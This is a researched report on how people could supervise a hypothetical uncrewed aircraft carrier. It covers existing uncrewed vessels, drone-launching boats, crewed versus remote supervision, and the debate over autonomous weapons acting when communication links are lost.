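# Human oversight and emergency control on an uncrewed aircraft carrier

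## What an uncrewed carrier would be, and what exists today

An uncrewed aircraft carrier would be a ship that launches, recovers and services aircraft with nobody living or working aboard in normal operation. None exists. In *The Future of Unmanned Autonomous Vehicles in the Maritime Battlespace* (Small Wars Journal, 2025), Brandon Schingh described a large vessel with little or no crew that would serve as a mobile base for flying, floating and underwater drones, and called the idea "purely speculative". Other analysts have proposed carriers that fly only drones. Navies today have partial precedents. Ships of a few hundred tons have made ocean passages with nobody aboard, small uncrewed boats have launched small aircraft in war, and much larger ships carry drones and their operators.

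A navy that removed the crew from a carrier would need another way to do everything the crew did, including monitoring, checking and stopping operations to keep the ship safe and its weapons under control.

### What a carrier's crew does

The US carrier *Theodore Roosevelt* had about 4,800 sailors in 2020, according to USNI News' *Theodore Roosevelt Carrier Strike Group Begins Second 2020 Deployment* (2020). Some of them steer the ship, keep a lookout, avoid collisions and hold the course and speed that aircraft need for landing. Engineers run the reactors, turbines, generators and pumps, and repair them at sea. On the flight deck, sailors tow aircraft, chain them down, fuel them, hook them to the catapults and search the deck for loose objects that a jet engine could suck in. Flight controllers decide which aircraft takes off or lands, and when. Landing signal officers stand beside the landing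 area and wave off any pilot whose approach looks wrong.

Specialized ordnance crews bring bombs and missiles up from the magazines, assemble them, load them onto aircraft and unload any that are not used. Every sailor trains in damage control, which means fighting fire, smoke and flooding, because a carrier holds fuel, explosives and running engines in one hull.

Much of this work also serves as oversight. On a US flight deck, even a junior sailor who sees something wrong can call off a landing. Without a crew, the ship would lose several thousand people who do this work and who might also notice a leak, a smell of burning or a badly fitted fuze.

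### Three kinds of carrier

News reports use "drone carrier" loosely, and it helps to keep three kinds of ship apart.

A crewed carrier can fly uncrewed aircraft. The US Navy plans to operate the MQ-25 Stingray, a Boeing drone that will refuel other aircraft in flight, from carriers that still have thousands of sailors aboard. People will direct the drone from a control centre on the ship.

A drone carrier is a ship that a navy has built or adapted to operate uncrewed aircraft, often with a smaller crew. All the large ones so far have people aboard. In *Portuguese Man-of-War, Reimagined for the Unmanned Age*, Hicks names several drone carriers: Turkey's *Anadolu*, which has flown uncrewed combat aircraft; a container ship that Iran converted; and small straight-deck ships that China has experimented with.

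An uncrewed carrier would have nobody aboard in normal operation. It would still count as uncrewed if a repair team visited it in port or landed on it in an emergency.

Portugal's *D. João II* is a good example of a drone carrier because its builders designed it for drones from the start. Hicks reports that it is 107.6 metres long, with a 94-metre flight deck and a stern ramp for surface and underwater vehicles. It has a core crew of 48 and room for 42 specialists, including drone operators, technicians and researchers. Libertad Digital's *Portugal revoluciona la defensa europea* (2026) gives its displacement as close to 7,000 tonnes.

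The ship is not yet in service. Naval Today's *Construction of Portuguese Navy’s drone carrier completed* (2026) reported that the Portuguese Navy announced the end of the construction contract on 27 November 2026. Equipment tests and crew training continue, and the navy expects the ship in Lisbon in April 2027. Earlier reports had put delivery in the second half of 2026.

*D. João II* has a crew of 48 on 7,000 tonnes, or about seven people per thousand tonnes. The *Roosevelt*, at roughly 100,000 tons, has nearly fifty per thousand tons. Automation explains only part of the difference. *D. João II* has no catapults or jet squadrons, and it carries no weapon systems, according to Kappelle (2026) in *Bouw Portugese dronecarrier door Damen afgerond*. Its main work will be surveillance and ocean research. The 42 specialists needed to fly and maintain the drones also nearly double the number of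 people aboard, which cancels a fair part of the saving.

### Ships that sail with nobody aboard

The closest thing to a ship with no crew is USX-1 *Defiant*, a demonstrator from the No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) programme run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. Its designers made no provision for anyone aboard at sea, so it has no bunks, galley or passageways. It is 180 feet (55 metres) long and weighs 240 tonnes before fuel and payload.

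DARPA's *NOMARS At-Sea Demo*, a running log, records the trials so far. *Defiant* left Port Angeles, Washington, in early September 2025 and reached Port Hueneme, California, after travelling more than 1,100 nautical miles in five days. During a week there, it docked and undocked under its own autonomy system and reached nearly 20 knots in a straight line. It also rehearsed refuelling at sea with nobody aboard. Another vessel passed a line and a probe across to *Defiant* and pumped water through. The method still needs people on the ship that supplies the fuel. *Defiant* then covered another 1,000 nautical miles autonomously and returned to Long Beach at the end of the month.

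Engineers spent the winter making changes to improve *Defiant*'s reliability. The ship was back on the water in February 2026, and by 27 March it was in final acceptance trials of new software for perception, navigation and machinery control. Naval Technology reports a May 2026 contract to test a new type of generator aboard. On 23 November the boatbuilder Arc announced in a press release, published by Seapower Magazine as *ARC TO POWER DARPA'S NO MANNING REQUIRED SHIP PROGRAM* (2026), that it would supply the ship's power management and electrical systems. Arc's design allows the high-voltage equipment to be started remotely, a job that used to need a technician on the spot.

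How long *Defiant* can stay at sea is uncertain. DARPA's design figure is up to a year without human intervention, while Arc's release gives up to 90 days. The trials have been far shorter, and the passage to Port Hueneme took five days at an average of about nine knots. Naval Technology gives the ship a range of 7,000 nautical miles, which is roughly a month of steaming at that speed. A year at sea would therefore require repeated refuelling or long periods of drifting. Greg Avicola, who manages the programme, has identified the central difficulty as reliability in harsh seas with nobody aboard to maintain the machinery, and the ship's winter in the yard is consistent with that.

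*Seahawk*, another American vessel, is smaller but closer to ordinary service. It is 42 metres long and 145 tons, according to The Straits Times' *Carrier strike group deploys with uncrewed ship in US Navy first*. The defence contractor Leidos delivered it in 2021, and the US Navy moved it from prototype to operational fleet on 14 April 2026, according to OKdiario's *Primera vez, según Leidos*. In October 2026 the Navy confirmed that it was at sea with the *Theodore Roosevelt* strike group, meaning the carrier and its escorts. It is the first uncrewed vessel to accompany a deployed group, not counting those small enough to stow on another ship, according to The Maritime Executive's *Unmanned Vessel Deploys With Carrier Strike Group for the First Time*.

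Accounts differ on when the group sailed. The Maritime Executive reports that the *Roosevelt* left San Diego on 8 October, while The Straits Times says it left in late September. On 8 September, Leidos was already describing *Seahawk* as deployed with the group. Carriers sometimes leave port for an exercise and start the deployment from sea, as the *Roosevelt* did in December 2020, and this may explain some of the difference.

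The deployment shows that an uncrewed ship can work inside a carrier group's communications and command arrangements. According to ExecutiveBiz's *Leidos Seahawk, Sea Hunter Demonstrate Navy Capabilities*, Leidos, the ship's maker, also says that *Seahawk* can be controlled through alternative links if the main one fails, and that in testing it followed its waypoints without GPS. The company claims a total of more than 200,000 nautical miles of autonomous operation across its vessels and software, which may include miles sailed with technicians aboard.

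Reports conflict on whether sailors from the carrier *Roosevelt* operated the uncrewed ship *Seahawk* during the 2026 Rim of the Pacific exercise near Hawaii. The Straits Times, citing Leidos, reports that they did. ExecutiveBiz, also citing Leidos, reports that a sister vessel, *Sea Hunter*, was the only medium uncrewed ship in the exercise. If carrier sailors did operate *Seahawk*, there or elsewhere, it would be the closest real case to an uncrewed ship supervised by the crew of a larger warship.

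*Seahawk* was unarmed when Leidos delivered it, and the Navy has not released its configuration for this deployment. Acting Navy Secretary Hung Cao invited an audience to "imagine having more guns out there", but that remark does not establish that the vessel is now armed.

### Uncrewed boats that launch aircraft

The published accounts of *Defiant* and *Seahawk* include no flying. For aircraft that take off from uncrewed vessels, the main evidence comes from Ukraine.

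Covert Shores' *First Daylight Look At Ukrainian Navy Maritime Drone With FPVs* reports that in December 2024 the commander of Ukraine's navy shared a video of a boat with a hangar for at least four quadcopters. Ukraine says that on 6 January 2025 such boats launched first-person-view (FPV) drones, small aircraft that a pilot flies through an onboard camera, against three Russian air defence vehicles in occupied Kherson. TWZ's *Ukraine claims its drone boats are now launching kamikaze FPV drones* treated this as the first such attack on land targets. TWZ could not verify the damage, but Russian military bloggers also wrote of drone boats launching FPVs.

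The uses have since multiplied. On 19 April 2026, Ukraine's military said it had shot down a Shahed, a long-range Russian attack drone, with an interceptor launched from an uncrewed vessel. Myronyshena's *Ukraine carries out first-ever interception of Shahed using naval drone platform* reported it as a first. The *Sea Baby*, a boat of Ukraine's security service, can carry FPV drones in side compartments that open during an attack. Russian accounts in Military Times' *Ukraine is launching strike-drones from everything* (2026) put the number at six to eight. In July 2026, Ukrainian marines lost one *Barracuda* boat to four Russian Lancet drones but still carried out their FPV drone strike, according to *Ukraine's Barracuda USVs Survive Lancet Attack to Launch FPV Drone Strike* (Struck-Feshchenko, 2026).

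Most of these reports are one side's accounts of its own successes, but there are enough of them, including some from the Russian side, to establish that uncrewed boats can launch aircraft in combat. They show little about carriers, because the attack drones fly one way. Nobody has to land, refuel, inspect or reload them, so a boat that releases half a dozen is closer to a missile launcher than to an airfield.

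Recovering aircraft is harder than launching them, and the evidence on recovery comes from trials with small aircraft. In a British demonstration for the Ministry of Defence in July 2026, a launcher on the uncrewed vessel *Pioneer* autonomously launched a tethered SkyRanger drone, according to Marine Technology News' *ACUA Ocean, Teledyne FLIR Defense Complete UAS, USV Demos*. TechRadar's *UK tests robot boat that can fly its own wired drone* reports that the boat also recovered the drone with nobody aboard. The tether made this a mild test of landing. NextGen Defense reports that an untethered drone from the German firms FLANQ and CiS took off from a 3.6-metre uncrewed boat in open water and returned to it. Researchers have also landed small quadcopters on an uncrewed boat in a US Navy test basin, according to *Evaluation of Fully Autonomous Shipboard Operations at the Maneuvering and Seakeeping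 Basin* (2026). None of these trials involved a heavy aircraft landing at high speed and catching an arresting wire.

### The distance from these vessels to a carrier

A Ford-class carrier, the US Navy's newest type, displaces about 100,000 tons, more than 400 times the weight of *Defiant*. Size helps in some ways, because a big ship moves less in a given sea and has room for spare generators and duplicate pumps that a small one cannot carry. But a big ship also has far more machinery that can fail, more compartments where a fire can start unseen, and enough fuel and explosives to make a small fault dangerous.

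The larger gap is in the kind of work. Set against the six jobs of a carrier's crew, the precedents look like this:

| Crew function | Nearest test without a crew | What remains untested |
|---|---|---|
| Ship handling | *Defiant*'s passages and dockings; *Seahawk* with a strike group | A very large ship holding a steady course for landings amid other traffic |
| Engineering | Days of running; refuelling rehearsal with water | Months of running; repairs at sea |
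| Deck work | Automatic launch and recovery of one small drone | Robots moving, securing and fuelling many aircraft on a rolling deck |
| Flight control | A few small drones from one boat | A full cycle of launches and landings, with faults and diversions |
| Weapons handling | Small drones that a boat carries ready to fire | Moving weapons from a magazine, loading them and making them safe again |
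| Damage control | No published trial | Finding and fighting a serious fire or flood |

Uncrewed vessels have so far avoided the need to automate two of these jobs, repair and dealing with damage. NOMARS avoids repairs at sea by using tough components and backups and doing maintenance in port. That might work for an uncrewed carrier's engines, but it would not work for its aircraft, which need inspection, fuel and often repair between flights. Ukraine accepts the loss of damaged boats, which cost a few hundred thousand dollars each, but no navy could treat a carrier that way, even with nobody aboard.

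Leidos's vessel *Ranger* test-fired an SM-6 missile from a modular launcher in 2021. But firing a missile already in its launcher is much simpler than fetching a bomb from a magazine, attaching it to an aircraft and handling it if the aircraft returns without dropping it.

### An example ship, and the vocabulary of oversight

This report uses an invented vessel, the *example ship*, to illustrate the problem of oversight. Its figures are assumptions. It displaces 40,000 tons, nearly 170 times as much as *Defiant* and well under half as much as a Ford-class carrier. It carries 24 uncrewed aircraft and 30 robots for deck work and maintenance. The people in charge are on a warship 20 nautical miles away, with a centre on shore as backup. A boat travelling at 30 knots would take 40 minutes to bring anyone across from the warship.

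Those people are *supervisors*. A supervisor watches one or more machines and can redirect or stop them from aboard the vessel, another ship or shore. A *remote operations centre* is where supervisors watch and control a vessel with nobody aboard. The example ship has two, one on the warship and one ashore.

A person can supervise a machine in two ways. With a human *in the loop*, the machine waits for a person's decision before it acts. A robot on the example ship might bring a missile to an aircraft and wait for a supervisor to approve loading it. With a human *on the loop*, the machine acts unless a person stops it. The same robot might tow an empty aircraft across the deck while a supervisor watches, ready to halt it. If the supervisor's link fails, a robot waiting to load a missile stays where it is, but one towing an aircraft keeps moving unless its designers have programmed it to do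 something else.

Remote piloting gives a person tighter control than either, since they steer throughout. A pilot at a mobile ground station normally steers the *Sea Baby*, but Military Times reports that the boat can navigate and operate by itself when jamming cuts or degrades the link. Within a minute, it may go from having a person steering to having nobody in the loop or on it. The terms therefore apply to a particular function at a particular moment, and calling a whole ship "human on the loop" leaves out which functions a person can still stop, and for how long.

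## The case for a small crew aboard and the case for supervision from elsewhere

Analysts who want fewer sailors on aircraft carriers disagree about whether to remove the last few dozen. One option, drawn from proposals for drone carriers, is to keep a small crew aboard to work beside the machines. The other is to leave no one aboard at sea and supervise the ship from a nearby warship or from shore. That option comes from the designers of much smaller vessels, and extending it to a carrier is an inference from their work.

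### A small crew among the machines

Scott Savitz, an engineer at the American think tank RAND, makes the fullest case for a carrier with fewer people in *RAND: What the U.S. Navy Really Needs* (2023). He argues that the US Navy has concentrated its strength in a few ships too valuable to risk. He would replace the single giant carrier at the centre of a strike group with several smaller ones that fly only uncrewed aircraft. These aircraft could take off and land under accelerations that would kill a pilot, so the decks could be shorter. The carriers would have conventional engines, which need fewer highly skilled people than reactors do, and uncrewed support ships would carry much of the fuel.

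Savitz would cut the crew in several other ways. One pilot aboard would supervise many aircraft, which would coordinate among themselves. Robots, some humanoid and some fist-sized, would take over part of the damage control, working in spaces people cannot enter. Drones designed to need little maintenance, even if they performed somewhat worse, would require fewer mechanics. The strike group's commander could move to another ship, along with some of the intelligence, administrative and medical staff.

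RAND also expects these cuts to have "a multiplicative effect", according to 19FortyFive's *‘Drone Carries’ Could Make Aircraft Carriers Obsolete*, because removing each operator also removes a large fraction of a support job, such as a cook's or a military police officer's. Suppose the example ship keeps ten posts staffed round the clock by three people each, for a total of 30 operators. If each operator needs six-tenths of a support person (an assumption, since RAND gives no figure), the crew comes to 48. Automating one post then removes three operators and nearly two support staff.

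The rule does not hold for very small crews. A crew of ten still needs a galley, drinking water, sewage treatment, life rafts and somebody with medical training, and cutting it to eight eliminates almost none of that. All of it can be removed once nobody is aboard. RAND's argument for a smaller crew, taken far enough, is therefore an argument for having no crew aboard.

Savitz nevertheless assumes that some people stay aboard, though he does not say how many. The best reason to keep them is that they can deal with faults nobody planned for. Engineers can install a spare generator, but if both generators draw on the same tank of dirty fuel, they will stop together. An engineer on board can switch tanks, clean the filters and restart one of them. Savitz expects 3-D printing to replace large stores of spare parts, but a person or machine would still have to find the fault, reach it and fit the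 part. In a scenario published in War on the Rocks, uncrewed US Navy vessels with nobody aboard to repair them limp home or sit in a foreign port while the Chinese carrier *Fujian* slips away unwatched.

People aboard would also help when radio links fail. 19FortyFive calls reliability and connectivity the biggest hurdle for drone carriers, because people must take part in decisions to use lethal force and must step in when the software cannot handle a situation. A supervisor aboard the example ship could communicate with the deck robots by cable, which a distant jammer cannot disrupt, and could approve or refuse the loading of a missile even if every antenna failed. Aircraft in the air would need a radio link wherever the supervisor was.

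Another reason for keeping a crew aboard is the naval tradition that a commander should share the ship's fate. A captain who may sink with the ship has a strong motive to keep it safe, and can smell a fire as well as see it on a screen. It is hard to test how much this improves decisions. Rear Admiral Derek Trinque, who sets requirements for the US Navy's surface ships, took a different view of command at an April 2026 hearing, saying that crewed and uncrewed vessels could work together without sacrificing the accountability traditional in command at sea (Senate Armed Services Committee, *To Receive Testimony on Maritime Unmanned Surface Vessels*, 2026). Shared fate also conflicts with Savitz's aim of building ships that the Navy is willing to put in danger, because admirals will hesitate to do that with 48 people aboard.

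Starting with a small crew would be more cautious. Both Savitz and Trinque draw a lesson from the Littoral Combat Ship, a class of small American warships with light crews and interchangeable equipment. Savitz blames its failure on untested technology. Trinque told the senators that the Navy had stacked new hulls, new systems and a new kind of modularity, and that it all "collapsed under its own weight". A carrier with new aircraft, new deck robots and nobody aboard would repeat that pattern. According to 19FortyFive, RAND would have the Navy first sail a drone carrier alongside a traditional one and learn from it before giving such a ship its own strike group.

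### Taking everyone off

By contrast, DARPA's NOMARS programme, which produced *Defiant*, had a firm requirement that no human would ever be aboard at sea, even during refuelling, according to DARPA's *No Manning Required Ship (NOMARS) Program to Build, Test, Demonstrate First Ship* (2022). The agency expects this to bring advantages in size, cost, reliability, efficiency through the water, and survival in rough seas and under attack. Naval News' *DARPA Releases First Official Video of NOMARS USX-1 Defiant USV* (2025) lists the same advantages as ones the programme intends to demonstrate, but the trials so far have been too short to settle most of them.

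A ship without living space can be smaller or carry more. In Naval News' *Serco, DARPA Launch NOMARS USX-1 Defiant* (2025), Ryan Maatta, an engineering manager at the ship's builder, Serco, said that leaving out living space gave *Defiant* a much larger payload for its size. The original solicitation, quoted in C4ISRNET's *DARPA’s latest mad science experiment*, also included savings in buying, operating and sustaining the ship. Maatta conceded that earlier uncrewed systems had kept people safe but cost no less than crewed ones, and said Serco had changed its whole approach to fix that.

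DARPA's reasoning for the claim about reliability is that a ship with no crew has nobody to repair it, so its designers have to build one that can run without repairs. According to the agency's 2022 release, as reprinted by I-Connect007, this required new approaches to power generation, propulsion, machinery arrangement and control. Maatta gave the target as 90 per cent reliability for a year at sea.

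That target suits a fleet of small vessels better than it suits a carrier. If it means a nine-in-ten chance of finishing the year without a disabling fault, about seven ships in a fleet of 70 would be disabled each year and the other 63 would keep operating. The US Navy is planning for about 70 medium uncrewed vessels. Rebecca Gassler, who buys robotic systems for the Navy, told the senators that it had budgeted about $6.2 billion for them, including upkeep, and assumed that each would last five years. That is less than $90 million per vessel. A carrier is one ship that may have to serve for decades. At the same odds, it would have about a two-in-three chance of at least one disabling fault in ten years, possibly with all 24 of its aircraft aboard.

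Other parts of DARPA's case are weaker for a carrier. An uncrewed ship can roll and pitch more than a crew could bear, but a carrier has to keep its deck steady enough for aircraft to land. An uncrewed ship can also have few doors or windows, which makes it harder to see on radar and harder for an intruder to enter, but a carrier needs a flight deck, aircraft lifts and large hangar openings.

Removing the last few dozen people from a carrier would also probably free a much smaller proportion of the ship than doing without a crew frees on *Defiant*. Suppose each person needs ten tons of ship for a bunk, food, water and everything else. Eight people would take up 80 tons, a third of *Defiant*'s weight. A crew of 48 on the example ship would take up 480 tons, little more than 1 per cent of its weight. Some requirements do not shrink in proportion to the crew, because even one person aboard needs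 air to breathe and a way to escape.

Even so, no sailors would die if an empty carrier sank, and design calculations don't capture that advantage. An admiral could use the ship as a decoy or leave it on station after a missile warning. Savitz himself argues that uncrewed vessels can go more freely into harm's way and need fewer layers of protection. He applies this to missile ships, which he would let sail empty while people on a crewed ship authorize every shot, but he does not explain why the same reasoning should not extend to the carrier.

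### How people would supervise an empty ship

Vessels that sail without a crew today already divide the work between software and people. *Defiant* has a voyage planner that chooses a route and a forward-looking sonar that helps it avoid obstacles in real time, according to Naval News. Supervisors of such a ship can set its destination and tasks, watch for exceptions and step in when needed. *Seahawk*'s backup links and the remote-start power system planned for *Defiant* support this kind of supervision. The American company HavocAI goes further with software that should allow one operator to coordinate large numbers of boats on missions that include combat, Small Wars Journal reports. All of these accounts come from the developers, and most concern navigation and machinery.

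On the example ship, the same method might start with a sensor reporting water in a pump room. A supervisor on the warship would look through a camera, close a valve, start a second pump and send a robot to inspect the pipe. The supervisor would also stop the robots from bringing up weapons until the cause was clear. If the robot found a cracked joint that it could not mend, the supervisor could keep that section shut until the ship reached port, or send people across by boat.

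A nearby warship is a good place for these supervisors. It can use short-range radio as well as satellites, and its engineers can reach the carrier in 40 minutes if the sea allows. Trinque told the senators that crewed ships would control uncrewed ones in the hardest combat conditions, and that the Navy was not moving toward an exclusively uncrewed fleet. "There is no Navy without sailors," he said, and he meant this to include uncrewed vessels. *Seahawk*'s deployment with the *Theodore Roosevelt* should show how well the arrangement works for a small vessel. Bradley Martin, a retired Navy captain now at RAND, told Breaking Defense that the deployment was a major step because everything before it had been testing.

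But a supervisor on a warship still needs a bunk, meals and someone to cook them. RAND's multiplier applies there as it would on the carrier, so moving 30 supervisors 20 nautical miles to a warship saves no support posts. The warship also has to stay near the carrier, and some navies will have fewer warships to spare. Parker's *Uncrewed and untested* describes Britain's latest defence plan as a blueprint for a fleet with fewer crewed surface combatants and greater reliance on large uncrewed vessels. An earlier American goal left more room for crewed ships, with 350 of them and 150 uncrewed ones, according to Galdorisi (2025) in *The U.S. Navy and the New “Hybrid Fleet”*.

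Supervisors ashore would not need bunks at sea, so the navy could add more of them without enlarging any ship. They could also go home after a shift. However, they would depend on long-distance links and could not do anything aboard by hand.

Wherever its supervisors sit, an uncrewed carrier would still need people to operate and maintain its aircraft. An article on the Alaska Veterans Museum's website gives US Air Force estimates of how many people this takes for each uncrewed aircraft: about 168 for a Predator, 180 for a Reaper and 300 for a Global Hawk. At the Reaper's rate, the example ship's 24 aircraft would need 4,320 people, not far short of the *Roosevelt*'s whole complement. The comparison is rough because the estimates are old, they come from a time when each aircraft needed several operators, and the Reaper is a land-based aircraft. Even so, it shows how easily counting only the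 people on board can mislead. This matters most for another of Savitz's arguments, made in *The US Navy's Uncrewed Future* (Savitz, 2025), that shrinking numbers of young people will make it harder to crew ships. Moving a job ashore helps if more people will take it there, but the navy still has to fill it.

### A ship that people can board when they need to

An optionally crewed ship would be a compromise. It would sail without people most of the time but have room for them to come aboard to bring it into port, make repairs, or stand by during high-risk work such as moving weapons. The US Navy has tried something similar with *Ranger* and *Nomad*, offshore vessels converted for autonomous operation and used in its Ghost Fleet Overlord programme. Sailors rode along on a Pacific voyage in 2023 to make sure the systems ran properly. Speaking to Naval News, Maatta contrasted such ships with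 *Defiant*, which he said would test whether a completely uncrewed vessel was feasible.

Optional crewing saves on wages and food, but the ship must still be designed for people, which offsets part of the saving. An engineer who comes aboard for six hours needs light, safe air, ladders, a toilet, a life raft and more than one way out of the machinery spaces. Passageways have to be wide enough for people to carry an injured colleague. All of this takes up the same room whether people use it every day or once a year. The ship also needs doors, which weaken the stealth and resistance to tampering that DARPA wanted. Its designers can keep a compartment filled with gas that will not support a fire only if they provide a reliable way to clear the gas before anybody goes in.

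Portable accommodation might recover some of the loss. The Navy wants its uncrewed vessels to carry equipment in standard shipping containers, with standard connections for power, cooling water and data. Trinque listed sensors, communications relays, logistics packages and weapons as contents. A navy could in principle fit out a container with bunks and lift it aboard before a port visit or a difficult operation. But an engineer working three decks down would still need ladders and escape routes, which the container would not provide.

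Visitors would also make the robots harder to oversee. On a ship that is normally empty, a towing robot can cross the hangar without checking for people. Before a repair team enters an area, supervisors would have to halt the robots there and make sure nobody restarted them from the warship or the shore. The team would also know the ship less well than a resident crew, and somebody would have to keep the team trained and close by. If the team waited on the warship, it would need bunks there.

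A large ship can accommodate visitors more easily than a small one. Adding space for 20 people would wreck *Defiant*'s design but would be a minor change to a 40,000-ton carrier. The carrier would still lose some stealth and some sealed compartments, though it could probably never have been as closed as *Defiant* anyway.

### Facts that would favour each view

Fault records from long voyages would help most in deciding whether to keep a crew aboard. If nearly every fault on a large uncrewed ship could wait for port or be fixed by remote command, the case for resident engineers would be weak. If deck robots jammed every few days in ways that only a person could clear, sending someone on a 40-minute boat trip each time would soon become intolerable. The records would have to cover aircraft handling as well as engines, because a ship that can reach port on its spare engine may still be unable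 to operate aircraft.

A navy would also need to count everyone on the carrier, the warship and the shore, including those who repair the robots between voyages. If the total barely fell when the last 48 people left the ship, recruitment would not be a reason to prefer either view. If it fell by much more than 48, that would support taking everyone off.

Naval architects could answer the design question on paper. They could draw two versions of the example ship with the same flight deck and aircraft, one for 48 people and one for nobody, and compare their size, cost and ability to survive damage. A large difference would support DARPA's reasoning at this scale, while a small one would favour a resident crew, or at least room for visitors.

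A small crew would also have to be useful in an emergency. With 48 people aboard a 40,000-ton ship, only about ten would be on duty at any moment. If trials showed that the crew and their robots could reach and control a fire that robots alone could not, that would be a strong reason to keep the crew. Otherwise, the navy would be putting 48 lives at risk for little gain in fighting fires. Long radio failures would favour having people aboard, unless the ship could stay safe on its own until contact returned.

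Finally, the choice depends on how the navy plans to use the ship. A navy that expects to send the ship within range of enemy missiles, and could accept losing it, has good reason to leave it uncrewed. A navy that would keep it out of range anyway, to protect the hull and 24 aircraft, gives up less by keeping people aboard.

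## The case for letting the ship act when cut off and the case for binding limits

Supervisors on a warship or ashore can direct an uncrewed carrier only while their radio links work, and an enemy will try to jam those links. The navy therefore has to decide beforehand what the ship may do alone. Engineers use the term *lost-link behaviour* for what a machine is programmed to do when it loses contact with its supervisor.

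Some officers and analysts argue that a warship must be able to keep fighting under orders people gave it before the link failed. The Red Cross, many governments and a coalition of campaign groups want binding law to limit what an autonomous weapon may attack, where and for how long, and to ensure that a person can still intervene. The dispute is about weapons, and none of the proposed rules would stop a ship from steering itself.

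### Fighting on under earlier orders

If an uncrewed carrier had to stop work whenever it lost contact, an enemy could keep its aircraft on deck without sinking it, by jamming its communications for as long as the jammer survived. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) gives a similar reason for military interest in lethal autonomous weapons generally, which could operate where an enemy had degraded or cut communications.

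Advance orders can be narrow or broad. A commander might order the example ship, if contact fails in the next six hours, to keep four aircraft on patrol, shoot down missiles that approach it, finish any attack a person has already approved and start no others. Broader orders might let the aircraft attack any enemy warship they find inside a marked area. The ship would act without a live link under either set of orders, but software would choose what to attack only under the broader one.

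In a 2017 article for the U.S. Naval Institute, Commander Shugart, an American submarine officer, argued for a carrier that could fight in such conditions. He proposed a ship that would fly only drones, possibly a *Zumwalt*-class stealth destroyer enlarged to 40,000 tons, the same displacement as the example ship. It would have no ordinary flight deck. Lifts would carry aircraft to automated catapults. Returning aircraft would land vertically, tail first, on pads, and machinery inside the ship would then move and store them. Without a flight deck, the ship might have room for missile launchers and need fewer escorts.

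Shugart expected automation to reduce the number of people needed and eventually allow flying around the clock, but he did not propose an uncrewed ship. He wanted officers who specialized in drones to command it, as aviators command today's carriers, so that the navy would learn to use the aircraft fully. He argued that drones on existing carriers play a secondary role to piloted aircraft.

Having no pilots would also let commanders take more risks. They could launch aircraft in weather that made recovery unlikely, send them on one-way missions at twice their normal combat radius, or order them to ram enemy aircraft once they ran out of ammunition. Some of these tactics would weaken a supervisor's power to intervene, because a recalled drone without enough fuel to return to the ship could only ditch or find another target.

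Shugart assumed that an enemy might well block communications, and he offered a partial remedy. Drones circling at high altitude could relay signals to ships and other aircraft when satellites were unavailable. On the moral objection to aircraft that attack without a person's say, he relied on precedent. Their use at sea, he wrote, would "break little new ground", because American forces already had weapons that were "lethal, and essentially autonomous in some operating modes". His examples included:

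- Aegis, which links a warship's radars to its missiles
- Phalanx, a gun that fires automatically at missiles in the last mile or so of their flight
- the Patriot air defence missile
- homing torpedoes and anti-ship cruise missiles
- a mine that releases a torpedo when it detects a submarine

Sending drones against designated targets, or into designated areas, would in his view differ little from the way such weapons already work.

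American doctrine has since moved some way towards his position. In April 2026 the Pentagon approved, without announcing it, new guidance on joint targeting, the procedure by which US forces decide what to fire at. Bloomberg News obtained a copy, and NDTV republished its report. A new chapter describes a future shift from the current practice, in which a human initiates actions, to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". That would be a move from a human in the loop to a human on the loop. The chapter adds that the speed of future war, and adversaries' progress in AI, may require completely autonomous systems.

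The same chapter states that AI "poses serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, which the document does not contain. It also cautions against relying too heavily on AI without human oversight and holds commanders responsible for the effects and timing of attacks, whatever tools they use. Asked about the document, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. Both accounts can be true, because the official described present practice and the chapter describes what may follow.

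The doctrine gives only limited support to letting a carrier act after it has lost contact. Its main argument is that people may be too slow to start every action themselves. But human monitoring needs a working link just as human approval does. When a jammer cuts the link, a weapon that was free to act under supervision becomes what American officials call "human out of the loop", selecting and engaging targets with no further intervention. Only the sentence about completely autonomous systems covers that case, and it is qualified with "may".

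### How far the comparison with existing weapons holds

Shugart's comparison works best for defending the ship itself. A missile flying at 300 metres per second covers its last nautical mile in about six seconds, too little time for a supervisor on another ship to study a picture and answer. Almost no civilian aircraft flies that fast and low straight at a warship, and the gun stops firing when the threat is gone. Such systems still make mistakes, as when US Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet during the 2003 invasion of Iraq, but there are good reasons to let them act quickly.

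An armed aircraft covers far more sea than a gun, and for far longer. If one of the example ship's drones flies at 400 knots and has fuel for five hours, it can reach any point within 1,000 nautical miles and return. That area is about a million times as large as the one a gun with a one-mile reach can cover. In five hours a merchant ship at 15 knots travels 75 nautical miles, so the ships that a commander saw on the screen at launch may have left and others may have taken their place. Shugart hoped that aerial refuelling would keep some drones up for days.

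Torpedoes and anti-ship missiles are closer to what Shugart had in mind, because they travel out of sight and strike without further orders. But a person normally picks the target first, which is why US policy classes "fire and forget" missiles of this kind as semi-autonomous, with a human in the loop, according to the Congressional Research Service. Shugart's phrase about designated targets or designated areas covers two different cases. A drone sent to attack a particular frigate resembles a long-range missile, but one sent to attack whatever warships it finds in an area has no human-chosen target, and US policy would put it in another category.

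The anti-submarine mine is the best precedent for letting a drone attack while cut off from its operators. The mine can wait far longer than an aircraft can fly, with no link to anyone, and nobody chooses the submarine it attacks. Autonomous weapons have therefore not been limited to a few seconds of self-defence. However, the mine stays where people put it, and almost all submarines are military, while an aircraft over a shipping lane has to tell a frigate from a tanker or a ferry. Mines also give little support to the case against special rules, because a treaty has covered some kinds of sea mine since 1907.

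A carrier also differs from every weapon on the list in that it can repeat an error, while a torpedo explodes only once. If each of the example ship's 24 aircraft flew two missions a day with two weapons per mission, and robots reloaded them each time, a single faulty rule about what counts as a warship could cause 96 wrong attacks before the next morning. A crew would probably notice after the first few, but if an uncrewed ship had lost contact, nobody would know until the link returned or another vessel reported the damage.

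### Limits on targets, area and time

Supporters of new law point out that the person who activates the weapon may not know exactly what it will strike, or when and where (News, *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?*, 2026). Yet the law of armed conflict requires attackers to distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take feasible precautions. It is hard to weigh the harm of an attack without knowing where and when it will happen.

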